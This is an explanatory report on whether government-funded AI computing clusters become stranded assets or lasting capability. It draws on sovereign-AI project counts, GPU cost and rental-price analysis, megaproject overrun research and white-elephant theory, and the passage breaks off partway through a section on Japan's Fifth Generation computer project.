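# Will national AI computing projects become stranded assets or lasting capability?

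## What sovereign compute projects are and how to tell if one is stranded

A sovereign compute project is AI computing capacity that a government builds, owns, leases or subsidises for stated national purposes. Examples include a state supercomputer for university researchers, a grant that helps a domestic cloud company buy chips, and a data centre campus backed by public money. Governments rarely did this before 2023. By mid-2026, about one country in three was backing sovereign AI in some form, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

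People disagree about what those countries will have gained from it in five or ten years. A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value before the end of its planned life because demand, technology or rules have changed. A new cluster can become one because AI chips age quickly and people who can use them well are scarce. But it can also leave a country with engineers, models and computing that it would otherwise have rented from abroad or gone without.

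The expensive part is the GPU, a specialised chip that does many arithmetic operations at once. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. Each server holds several GPUs, and a fast network joins racks of servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one calculation. To train a model, the cluster processes a huge body of text or images for weeks or months and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run uses the whole cluster until it ends, while inference depends on customers, whose small requests arrive at all hours in varying numbers.

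Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and its successor, the H200, belong to the Hopper generation. The B200, B300 and GB200 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Analysts often measure mixed clusters in "H100 equivalents", where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100.

### What governments are buying

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* is the fullest public count, listing 185 projects as of June 2026. CNAS includes a project when a government explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic computing, models or data. Of these projects, 59% are infrastructure: data centres, supercomputers, GPU clusters and schemes that give researchers or firms access to them. Another 32% are model projects, many of which adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The remaining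 9% are national datasets. The index excludes the United States and China (CNAS, *Sovereign AI Index*, 2026), so these figures include none of China's local computing centres.

New government AI projects are shifting towards hardware. Infrastructure made up 80% of the 41 projects launched in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. That is a reason to worry about stranding, because chips lose value faster than a good national dataset does. Datasets can also lose value as models get better at learning from less data. But Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* argues that a dataset holds its value if someone keeps it up to date, the law allows its use and rivals would struggle to collect the same material. One example is the Māori speech collection of Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that licenses the recordings on terms that keep the benefits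 with the community.

The money is far more concentrated than the projects. Ten spenders account for roughly 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

CNAS warns that these sums combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the source documents do not consistently distinguish them. Individual entries are also hard to interpret. The index lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Blackwell GPUs. That is about $900,000 per GPU, many times the price of a chip, so the budget must cover much more than the disclosed chips. The University of Cape Town has a far smaller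 grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) for a shared African research cluster and has not published how many GPUs it will contain. Dividing a country's announced spending by the price of a chip therefore does not give its computing capacity.

CNAS finds four motives, which often overlap. The first is security, as governments want to protect sensitive data and keep access to advanced AI for defence and intelligence. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, adds that a government storing its data with a foreign cloud company, especially an American one, takes on legal and jurisdictional risk. The second motive is economic, covering investment, jobs and productivity at home. The third is cultural, as states want systems that handle their languages and norms well. The last is independence from the United States and China, though more than three fifths of the projects disclose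 at least one foreign partner. People differ considerably in how much independence they have in mind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the World Economic Forum's definition, which is about reducing reliance on foreign technology, with IBM's, which is about an organisation's or nation's control over its own systems.

Much of the disagreement about whether these projects fail comes from different views of why they are built. Sceptics see prestige projects, in which a ministry opens a supercomputer that few people have work for, and the resulting national model loses to a free one from abroad. Some defenders see durable public infrastructure that trains engineers, serves people who cannot pay commercial rents, and leaves behind a building with a power connection. Others see insurance, and think a half-empty cluster is worth its price if it still runs when a foreign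 supplier cuts the country off. The sceptics and the first group of defenders disagree about facts that someone could in principle collect, namely who uses the machines and what those users would have done otherwise. The insurance argument is harder to test because it depends on how likely a cut-off is and whether the cluster would keep working through one.

### Four ways to fail

Some projects never produce any computing because the government announces a site but the grid connection, permits or financing never come. Delays are less severe but more common. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt commercial data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment. A one-year delay would cost the American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They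 estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. They also warn that, as operators commit to chip deliveries years ahead, late power could leave chips ageing in a warehouse.

A finished cluster can sit idle because few local researchers know how to use it, because applying for access takes longer than their projects do, or because the network is too slow for large training runs. An idle cluster is not necessarily stranded, since idleness can be fixed. A change in access rules, for example, can fill it within months. It becomes stranded if users arrive only after the chips have lost their value.

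A cluster can also be busy and obsolete at once. Its queue may be full even though newer chips would do the same work for a fraction of the cost, or the cluster is too small for the job that justified it. Whether a cluster or model is obsolete depends on its purpose. CNAS reports that every model in its index that a government-backed team trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Such models were out of date from the start if the aim was to compete with Moonshot. But the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of these government-backed models, Switzerland's Apertus, into a system that translates confidential documents better than Llama Scout, a model from the much larger American company Meta.

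The hardest failure to see is a full cluster whose users would otherwise have rented the same hours from a private cloud. Every measure of use looks excellent, but the country has gained no capacity and has only transferred public money to firms that were going to buy computing anyway. Tech Policy Press describes a version in which the host government grants discounted electricity and a tax holiday, and the value goes straight to the investor. Detecting this failure requires data on what users did before the subsidy and what they could afford without it, and operators seldom publish either.

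A white elephant usually means a project that costs more than its social benefit but that a government builds or keeps for other reasons, often political. Any of the four failures can produce one.

### Five measures of use

Ministries, operators and journalists all quote "utilisation", usually without saying utilisation of what. It is roughly the share of installed capacity doing work, but people count different things as work and divide by different totals. A hypothetical site has room for 10,000 GPUs. The owner has installed 8,000 and switched on 7,200. On average, three quarters of those, 5,400, are running a job at any moment. The jobs reach 40% of the arithmetic speed on the chip's data sheet. Customers pay for 6,800 GPUs, whether they use them or not.

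| Measure | What it compares | Invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | GPUs installed, against GPUs the site has room for | 80% |
| Machines switched on | GPUs with power on, against GPUs installed | 90% |
| GPU load | Share of the time that a switched-on GPU has a job | 75% |
| Effective training throughput | Useful arithmetic done, against the rated speed of the busy chips | 40% |
| Paid use | GPUs that customers pay for, against GPUs installed | 85% |

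A press officer could honestly cite any of these. Combined, they mean that the site does the rated work of 2,160 GPUs, or 27% of those installed.

The number of racks filled rises when hardware is delivered, so it measures purchasing more than use. The number of machines switched on is little better. GPU load can overstate use because the common monitoring tools count a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even one that is waiting for data. Effective throughput comes closest to what a government thinks it is paying for, but few public operators report it. It falls short of the rated speed even on well-run clusters, because chips wait for one another across the network and one broken machine can halt a training run and send it back to its last saved copy.

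Paid use measures how much computing capacity customers pay for, which can differ from how much they use. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI developers that signed long leases to secure scarce chips and kept paying while the servers sat idle between training runs. By this measure, those servers were fully used. Many state clusters give time away to researchers, so their paid use can be close to zero even when the queue is months long.

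Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 70% utilisation for a commercial data centre, with nearly full use while the chips are new and training models, and less than 70% once they move to inference. A national cluster that serves chatbots at 60% GPU load is therefore used about as much as a private one would be, while one at 20% is used far less.

### The cost of an hour that someone uses

Idleness and ageing enter the same sum:

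cost per used GPU-hour = (purchase price ÷ life in hours + running cost per hour) ÷ utilisation

The bracketed term is the cost of owning one GPU for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Dividing by utilisation spreads the cost of idle hours over the busy ones. Using GPU load as the measure of utilisation gives the cost of a busy hour, while using effective throughput gives the cost of an hour of useful arithmetic, which is always higher.

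Suppose a government pays $40,000 per GPU, including the chip's share of the server and network, and $0.60 an hour for power, cooling and staff. Spread over four years, or 35,040 hours, the purchase costs $1.14 an hour, which brings the total to $1.74. Each hour of actual use then costs about $1.94 at 90% utilisation and $5.81 at 30%.

| Useful life | 90% utilisation | 70% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
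| Two years | $3.20 | $4.12 | $9.61 |
| Four years | $1.94 | $2.49 | $5.81 |
| Six years | $1.51 | $1.94 | $4.54 |

Running chips for six years at 70% utilisation costs the same as running them for four years at 90%. A government that can find modest work for old chips may therefore do as well as one that runs new chips near full capacity and then scraps them. Cutting the chips' life from four years to two does less damage than letting utilisation fall from 90% to 30%, though the two tend to happen together because users leave old machines.

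The formula is crude. It slightly overstates the cost of idle chips, which draw less power, and it leaves out insurance value and the cost of capital, which at a real rate of 6% would add about 14 cents to each hour of ownership. But it is useful for comparing owning a GPU with renting one. In the four-year case, the cluster breaks even at 74% utilisation if the rent is $2.35 an hour, and at 53% if it is $3.28. At $1.70 it cannot break even at any utilisation. All three rents were market prices for an H100 at some point in the twelve months to September 2026.

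### How fast the chips lose value

The useful life in the formula is a guess, and investors disagree about it. Cloud companies that write off their GPUs over six years report higher profits than they would over three or four. Michael Burry, who is known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in 2025 that the large technology companies were lengthening these periods to make their earnings look better. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume replacement every four years, and elsewhere give a range of three to six.

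For a while, rental prices seemed to support Burry's view. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a post by the data centre services company Introl, reported that H100 rents had fallen 64% from their shortage-era level. Amazon's cloud arm cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025. Most observers expected prices to keep falling with the arrival of Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply.

The fall in H100 rents then reversed. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the rent on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed H100 leases at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and a few committed until 2028. By 7 September the hourly price on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, had reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) in the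 Korean outlet iNews24. The H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75. The four-year-old H100 was earning about half as much as the B200, which is a generation newer, and more than it had earned a year before.

For a government, the reason rents for old chips rose matters more than the rise itself. If they rose because buyers could not get new chips, the rise will end when supply catches up. Most accounts favor this explanation, and *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報), adds that a rise of nearly 60% in H100 rents over a year may reflect tighter credit. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests a more lasting cause. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Anyone can run such a model on rented older hardware, so every good open-weight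 release creates new work for old GPUs. Ornn sells GPU price data and has an interest in an active market for old chips, but the mechanism is plausible. It applies particularly well to national clusters, since running open-weight models is much of their purpose.

In late November 2026 the market turned again, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary from the Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社), reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. The newswire attributed the drop to more expensive financing, construction bottlenecks and a new American export order that left surplus chips in the United States. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between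 $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive.

Prices for short rentals moved much less. *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*, in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times, compares the reported collapse in long-term contract prices with Ornn's indexes for the previous month, in which the B300 fell nearly 11%, the B200 fell about 2%, and the older H200 rose almost 8%. The H200's rise does not show that old chips are safe, because multi-year contract prices reportedly fell hardest, and those reflect what a GPU-hour is expected to be worth over the next three to five years, which is also the horizon of a government cluster. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI output plunged. This is another reason for caution, since companies cannot indefinitely pay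 more for each hour of computing while charging less for what it produces.

How a state cluster compares with the market depends on which market price is used. SemiAnalysis points out that companies that rent out GPUs on demand tend to fix a price and let utilisation vary, so posted prices lag behind real demand, while most of the volume is traded in private contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised rent of an H100 in mid-October 2026 at $3.53 an hour, and an index of actual transactions at $2.74. At those prices, a ministry that measured its savings against advertised rents would overstate them by $0.79 per GPU-hour, more than a quarter of the transaction price.

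Resale prices would settle some of this, but there is little good data on them. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, a report from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, Laurent (2026) collected asking prices for the A100, the generation before the H100. New cards with 40 gigabytes of memory were listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at around $7,800, while a Reddit commenter put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that these figures don't establish a general discount. They are consistent with a chip keeping either a fifth or 70% of its value, so a treasury would be unwise to count on selling its old GPUs.

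The building and its grid connection outlast the chips. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a data centre runs for twelve years with new chips every four, so it uses three sets of GPUs, and computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost. A government that budgets for only one set has paid for perhaps four to six years of computing, after which it has to find most of the original sum again.

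## What research on megaprojects and white elephants predicts

Governments have long misjudged the cost and use of large projects, and researchers have collected the results of thousands of them. The best-known collection belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more and take years to build. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reported that his database held more than 16,000 projects. Only the largest sovereign compute projects qualify as megaprojects, but Flyvbjerg has also studied thousands of small IT projects. A ministry planning a cluster has to forecast its cost and use, just as it would for a railway.

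### Cost overruns and missing users

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget. Flyvbjerg compares the estimate at the decision to build with the final cost, adjusted for inflation, and does the same for benefits such as passenger numbers where he can. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than planned on average and drew 51.4% less demand, which together would roughly triple the cost per passenger. Roads cost 20.4% more, and half of the traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. Planners don't seem to learn much from these errors, as *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (2013) reports no improvement in accuracy over 30 years.

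Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for budget, schedule and benefits. He assumes that one in ten meets each target and multiplies the three shares. This treats the targets as independent, although he argues in the same paper that delays cause both cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. Projects that finish on time should therefore be more likely to meet the other two targets, so the true share is probably higher than one in a thousand.

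The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives a fuller breakdown by project type. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg owns, prepared it using an enlarged version of his database. In the table, the 80th percentile is the result that four projects in five matched or beat.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Mean cost overrun | Median | 80th percentile | Median benefit shortfall | 80th percentile |
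|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% | 30% | 64% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% | 7% | 35% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% | 14% | 47% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% | 4% | 48% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 85% |

The benefit columns cover far fewer projects, including 132 for rail, 211 for IT and only 21 for buildings. For rail, the average overrun is 30%, compared with 44.7% in Flyvbjerg's 2014 figures, and the average demand shortfall is 25%, compared with 51.4%. The differences arise partly because the consultancy excluded the most extreme 5% of projects at each end from the means. Anyone who quotes a single number for "the average megaproject" should say which sample it comes from.

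### The long tail in IT

The median IT project in the table came in exactly on budget, but the average one ran 42% over because a minority had very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, had already found the same pattern in 1,471 projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The researchers asked 367 firms for their records, and 29 agreed. Some of these were consultancies with many clients, so the 29 supplied data on 2,739 projects at 872 firms. The other 2,653 projects came from freedom of information requests to 104 US government agencies. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimate and a final cost, the median project matched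 its estimate, but the mean project cost 1.8 times as much. In the worst case, a small workflow job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

In that sample, 495 projects, about one in nine, cost more than twice their estimate. For these, the researchers fitted a power law, which implies:

share costing more than *x* times the estimate = (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

The formula implies that about 41% of these projects would cost more than four times the estimate, and 12% more than ten times. Overruns that large would almost never happen under the bell curve that many managers assume. The actual record beyond ten times is even worse than that. The formula's exponent is so low that the variance is infinite, so the spread of past overruns is not a stable basis for calculating a safety margin.

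Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail arises because components depend on one another, so a fault in one sets off faults in others. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a power law, which makes the explanation possible but doesn't prove it.

Public IT projects follow the same pattern. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical project stayed on budget but took 24% longer than planned, and that 18% overran their budgets by more than a quarter. Each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Among the British projects in the UK government report, 171 IT projects ran only 9% over budget on average, but 36 with schedule data took 78% longer than planned, and 16 with benefit data delivered 29% less than planned. That last sample is below the minimum of 20 that the consultancy itself recommends.

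### Why forecasts fail, and why solar farms do better

Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts mainly to optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect one's own project to go well, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. He quotes former San Francisco mayor Willie Brown, who wrote that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment."

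Honest error and deliberate distortion are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce low estimates, but they call for different remedies. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) points out that honest forecasters want to improve their accuracy, so giving them better data helps. Officials who lowered the numbers on purpose don't want a more accurate forecast, so someone outside the project has to impose one on them.

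Competition for funds favors projects with exaggerated forecasts, a pattern Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". If several regions bid for a national AI campus and the ministry picks the one with the best ratio of promised benefits to cost, it will tend to pick a bid that exaggerates.

Planners also tend to see their project as unique, which keeps them from learning from others, and a one-off design makes that belief partly true. Solar farm builders, by contrast, install thousands of identical panels, get faster as they go, and can fix one faulty panel without stopping the rest. The first rows can generate power before the last are in place, whereas a nuclear plant earns nothing until nearly everything works.

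Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner rank project types by how often costs run far out of control. According to the Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail*, this happens less often with solar, wind, electricity grids, fossil-fuel generation and roads, and more often with nuclear power, the Olympic Games, IT, hydropower and defence. Boston University researchers outside Flyvbjerg's circle found a similar pattern in energy. The average energy project in their study cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, and nuclear plants had an average overrun of 102.5%. Flyvbjerg's own figure for nuclear is 120%. Solar carried the lowest investment risk in the Boston study, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

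An AI cluster belongs partly at each end of the range. Its servers are identical factory products, much like solar panels, but its job-scheduling software and any national model a government wants to train are IT. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other project types and found its cost risk uniquely high. They blame bespoke design and hasty decisions, and recommend modular design and slower planning.

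### Forecasting a cluster from other projects' outcomes

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar finished projects. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who noticed that people plan from the details of their own case and ignore how similar cases turned out. Forecasters choose a class of past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and find where the new project falls in it.

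Suppose a ministry plans a cluster of 5,000 GPUs and expects an average GPU load of 70%. At $40,000 per GPU, as in the earlier example, the base cost estimate is $200 million before any allowance for risk.

No published reference class consists of AI clusters, so the ministry has to borrow one. IT projects are the obvious choice. Buildings are also a candidate, since a data centre is a building with a grid connection, and railways are useful for demand because they too are expensive infrastructure that depends on users turning up. Applying the percentages in the UK report to the ministry's plan gives this:

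| Reference class | Cost, median | Cost, 80th percentile | GPU load, median | GPU load, 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | $200 million | $300 million | 70% | 11% |
| Buildings | $226 million | $368 million | 67% | 36% |
| Rail | $238 million | $320 million | 49% | 25% |

A ministry that wants a four-in-five chance of staying within budget would therefore set aside $300 million if it accepts IT projects as the right comparison. Planners often add a flat 10% instead, which would bring the budget to $220 million. The average overrun also matters to a government that runs many projects, because its total spending depends on the average. Average IT overruns of 42% and benefit shortfalls of 21% would raise the cost of each used GPU-hour from the planned $2.49 to $4.02.

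These numbers are rough. The IT benefit figures measure cash savings, not use, and an 11% GPU load seems too low for a free service with any publicity. The ministry could also object that servers have known prices. That is a fair reason to lower the cost adjustment if the supplier has signed a fixed-price contract, but it has no bearing on demand. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such changes can reintroduce the original bias, and accepts them only on strong evidence.

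The method has a decent record. The UK government report cites a study of 420 Turkish buildings in which it beat conventional estimates, and another of 56 construction projects in which it beat two standard techniques. In the second study, it worked best when the reference projects came from the same company. But a study of 65 chemical projects concluded that it suits only large, uniform groups of projects. Oxford Global Projects built much of its business on this approach, so its favourable review deserves some caution.

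### Why a politician might prefer the worse project

Governments may build bad projects through self-deception, but *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017), a corrected version of a 2005 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, explains why they might also do so on purpose. Robinson and Torvik motivate the theory with African cases. Their 2002 working paper describes a state factory in Ghana for mango products that had no local market. Its planned capacity was several times world trade in such products, and the government's own report noted that the area had only a few scattered mango trees.

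The model has two regions of equal size, each with its own politician. A politician cares most about his own income and somewhat about his region's. One of them holds office. Events then run in this order:

1. The incumbent decides whether to build a project in either region. A project hires local workers, which makes labour scarcer and raises private incomes there. Both politicians also promise taxes and cash transfers.
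2. People vote. They compare what each politician would do for their income, but ideology and a random swing in popularity also affect the result.
3. The winner sets taxes and transfers, and decides whether to keep running whatever the incumbent built.

Nobody can bind himself to a promise. Voters know that the winner would rather keep public money than hand it out, so they ignore promises of cash. They also know which projects each politician would keep open. Let *P* be a project's profit after the election, which is negative if it runs at a loss, and *G* the amount by which it raises private income in the incumbent's region. Let *α*, which is less than one, be the weight a politician gives to his own region's income. Then:

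- the incumbent keeps the project open if *P* + *αG* ≥ 0
- the rival, who doesn't care about that region, keeps it open only if *P* ≥ 0

Both politicians would keep a profitable project open, so the region gains from it whoever wins and has no reason to reward the incumbent for building it. Only the incumbent would keep a modestly loss-making project open, so its supporters lose their income if he loses office. This raises his chance of re-election from ½ to ½ + *hG*, where *h* is larger when random swings in popularity are smaller.

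An example with invented numbers shows when he gains from this. Let *α* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 and *G* = 10, and let either project cost him 25 to build. *R* is the value of holding office for another term.

| | Efficient project | Loss-making project |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after the election (*P*) | 40 | −3 |
| Who would keep it open | Either politician | The incumbent only |
| Incumbent's chance of re-election | 50% | 60% |
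| Net value to the incumbent | 5 | 0.1*R* − 18.8 |
| Net value to society | 35 | −8 |

The incumbent values the loss-making project at −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2 a term, so he would run it, and his rival would close it at once. Once office is worth more than 238, he prefers the project that costs society 8 to the one that earns it 35. (The last row also needs values for the labour market. In the paper's notation these are *b* = 1,050, *c* = 2,000 and *γ* = 0.2.)

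The result depends heavily on how much holding office is worth, which Robinson and Torvik use to explain why governments with large oil revenues launched so many bad projects. It is also more likely when voters care more about their incomes, because a project can then swing more votes. High wages make it less likely because they raise the cost of buying support with jobs. It would disappear if politicians could make binding promises of cash, which would win the same votes more cheaply.

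The theory predicts that new governments will drop their predecessors' projects. Robinson and Torvik cite road spending in Kenya. President Kenyatta's home provinces received 44% of the money under his rule, 28% within a year of President Moi taking over, and 16% by 1986. The share going to Moi's home provinces rose from 32% to 67%.

The model fits data centres less well than roads or factories. A finished data centre employs few people, so it does little for local wages, and its political value more likely comes from helping a domestic chip maker, a cloud company or a construction firm that one party favours. The model also does not cover local officials in China, who answer to superiors instead of voters.

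Private partners can produce white elephants without any electoral motive. *The Simple Economics of White Elephants* looks at concessions, in which a firm builds a public facility and earns its money from running it. These firms have little reason to check beforehand whether a particular project will be profitable, because projects are profitable on average. They have even less reason if the government limits their losses. The same reasoning applies to subsidies for private GPU clouds, especially where a state guarantees that someone will buy the GPU hours. The paper's remedy is to make the length of the concession depend on actual demand.

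### Disputes over Flyvbjerg's data

Some researchers think Flyvbjerg's figures are too gloomy. Chapman (2024), who works at the same Oxford business school, complains in *Project delivery performance* that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database because its list of projects is not public. Using public records, he studied all 138 major road schemes that England's state road company finished between 2001 and 2016. The typical overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes came in on or under budget. In the later half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6% less than planned. Of the schemes with benefit data, 93% were worth at least what they cost.

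That is far from the median overrun of 18% that the UK government report gives for 202 British road projects. The periods differ, and part of the gap may come from contingency. The consultancy removes any allowance for risk from the original estimate before it measures the overrun, so a road that spent exactly its reserve still appears over budget. Chapman compares the final cost with the forecast at the investment decision. Chapman's measure is more useful to a finance ministry that always budgets for a reserve, and the consultancy's is more useful to one deciding how large the reserve should be.

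Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that their samples are not random, but argue that projects actually perform worse than their data show, because firms willing to share records probably manage projects better than those that refuse, and because the data leave out cancelled projects. This is plausible for IT. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole database, since Chapman studied a complete population of projects and found much smaller overruns. But his projects come from one experienced agency that repeatedly builds the same thing, while few ministries have built even one AI cluster.

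The two camps also disagree about when to start measuring. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the final decision to build, which he defends as the international standard. Critics such as the construction researcher Peter Love prefer the later price in the building contract, which usually gives smaller overruns. The choice matters mostly for the worst projects. In the UK report, the median IT overrun is zero from both the first outline and the final version of the business case, but the 80th percentile is 111% from the first outline and 50% from the final version. Both versions are usually much more specific than a prime minister's announcement.

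### The hiding hand

Another objection is that planners' tendency to underestimate difficulty can be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that a "hiding hand" conceals a project's difficulties from its planners, who would never have begun had they known. Once committed, they find that they also underestimated their own inventiveness, and they solve the problems. On this view, the two errors roughly cancel out, and accurate forecasts would stop useful projects.

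Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had tilted the analysis towards unexpected successes. The theory also requires people to underestimate both costs and benefits, whereas they usually underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes the opposite case, in which people overlook difficulties that they then fail to solve creatively. After three critics defended Hirschman, Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, conceded that benefits sometimes exceed costs in the way Hirschman described, but denied that this is typical.

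Flyvbjerg is probably more accurate than Hirschman about how often projects succeed, but his data are weaker on the kind of benefit Hirschman had in mind. The UK report compares benefits from the first years of operation with the forecast, so it would miss a project that succeeds slowly or for a reason nobody planned. That is a serious gap for a railway, which has decades to attract passengers. A GPU cluster has perhaps four to six years before its chips need replacing, so late demand helps it less. The skills of the people who ran it could still produce benefits later, so a fair assessment of a national cluster has to follow those people after the machines are gone.

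### What to expect of AI clusters

The evidence suggests that cost overruns will be small, because the equipment is modular, its price is known when the government signs, and construction is short. Carnegie estimates 22 to 42 months from approval to running chips. At Budzier and Flyvbjerg's rate, that would add roughly 8 to 15 points of cost risk, compared with 42 points for a ten-year project. Delays should occur mainly in the grid connection and the building, which are less standard.

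A project with a low cost overrun could still be a failure, though. A ministry that runs short of money can buy fewer GPUs and report that it stayed within budget, whereas a railway with half its track is useless. It is therefore better to compare the cost per GPU installed with the cost per GPU announced.

The outlook for benefits is worse. Rail has the largest typical shortfall in the table, and a cluster resembles a railway in that the government commits the money before it knows who will use it. But free cloud credits can fill a cluster within weeks, so high use is weaker evidence of benefit than a full train is. Four of the predictions can be checked against the cases in the following sections.

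| Prediction | What would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Servers cost about what the government expected, and delays come from power and buildings | A large overrun on the hardware itself | Britain, the European Union, the Gulf |
| Use in the first years falls short of the plan | High GPU load soon after opening, from users who lacked other access | South Korea, India, the European Union |
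| The most ambitious announcements deliver the smallest share of what they promised | Large campuses that open at full size and on time | The Gulf, the European gigafactories |
| A new government drops projects that served its predecessor's supporters | A successor that keeps paying for them | Britain, South Korea |

There are too few cases to test for a long tail of extreme cost overruns. Even if one cluster in nine cost more than twice its estimate, as in the IT sample, a set of ten would include no such overrun about a third of the time.

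## Earlier state computing projects whose outcome is known

No AI cluster has reached the end of its service life, but governments have completed or abandoned older computing projects. Whyman writes in *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a December 2025 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that sovereign infrastructure has a poor record and "often becomes stranded investment". Brookings (2026) also lists stranded public investment among the risks of sovereign AI. The closest precedents are a Japanese attempt to build a new kind of computer, two French cloud companies, a pair of cloud ventures centred on Germany, and a Japanese supercomputer that was heavily used for seven years.

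### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982, after three years of study and well over a hundred committee meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who took part. The planners wanted a thousand-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. They planned for the project to last ten years, but it ran for eleven.

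MITI paid for all of the Fifth Generation Computer Project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.5 million. A two-year follow-on project cost another 2.6 billion yen. A new laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led the research with staff on loan from the computer manufacturers. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, reports that ICOT had 90 researchers in fiscal 1991 and that another 500 people worked on the project at outside companies.

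The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yui's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find Yui's grandparent without instructions on how to search. Each such step is a logical inference. The planners expected AI programs to consist largely of these inferences and wanted many processors to carry them out at once.

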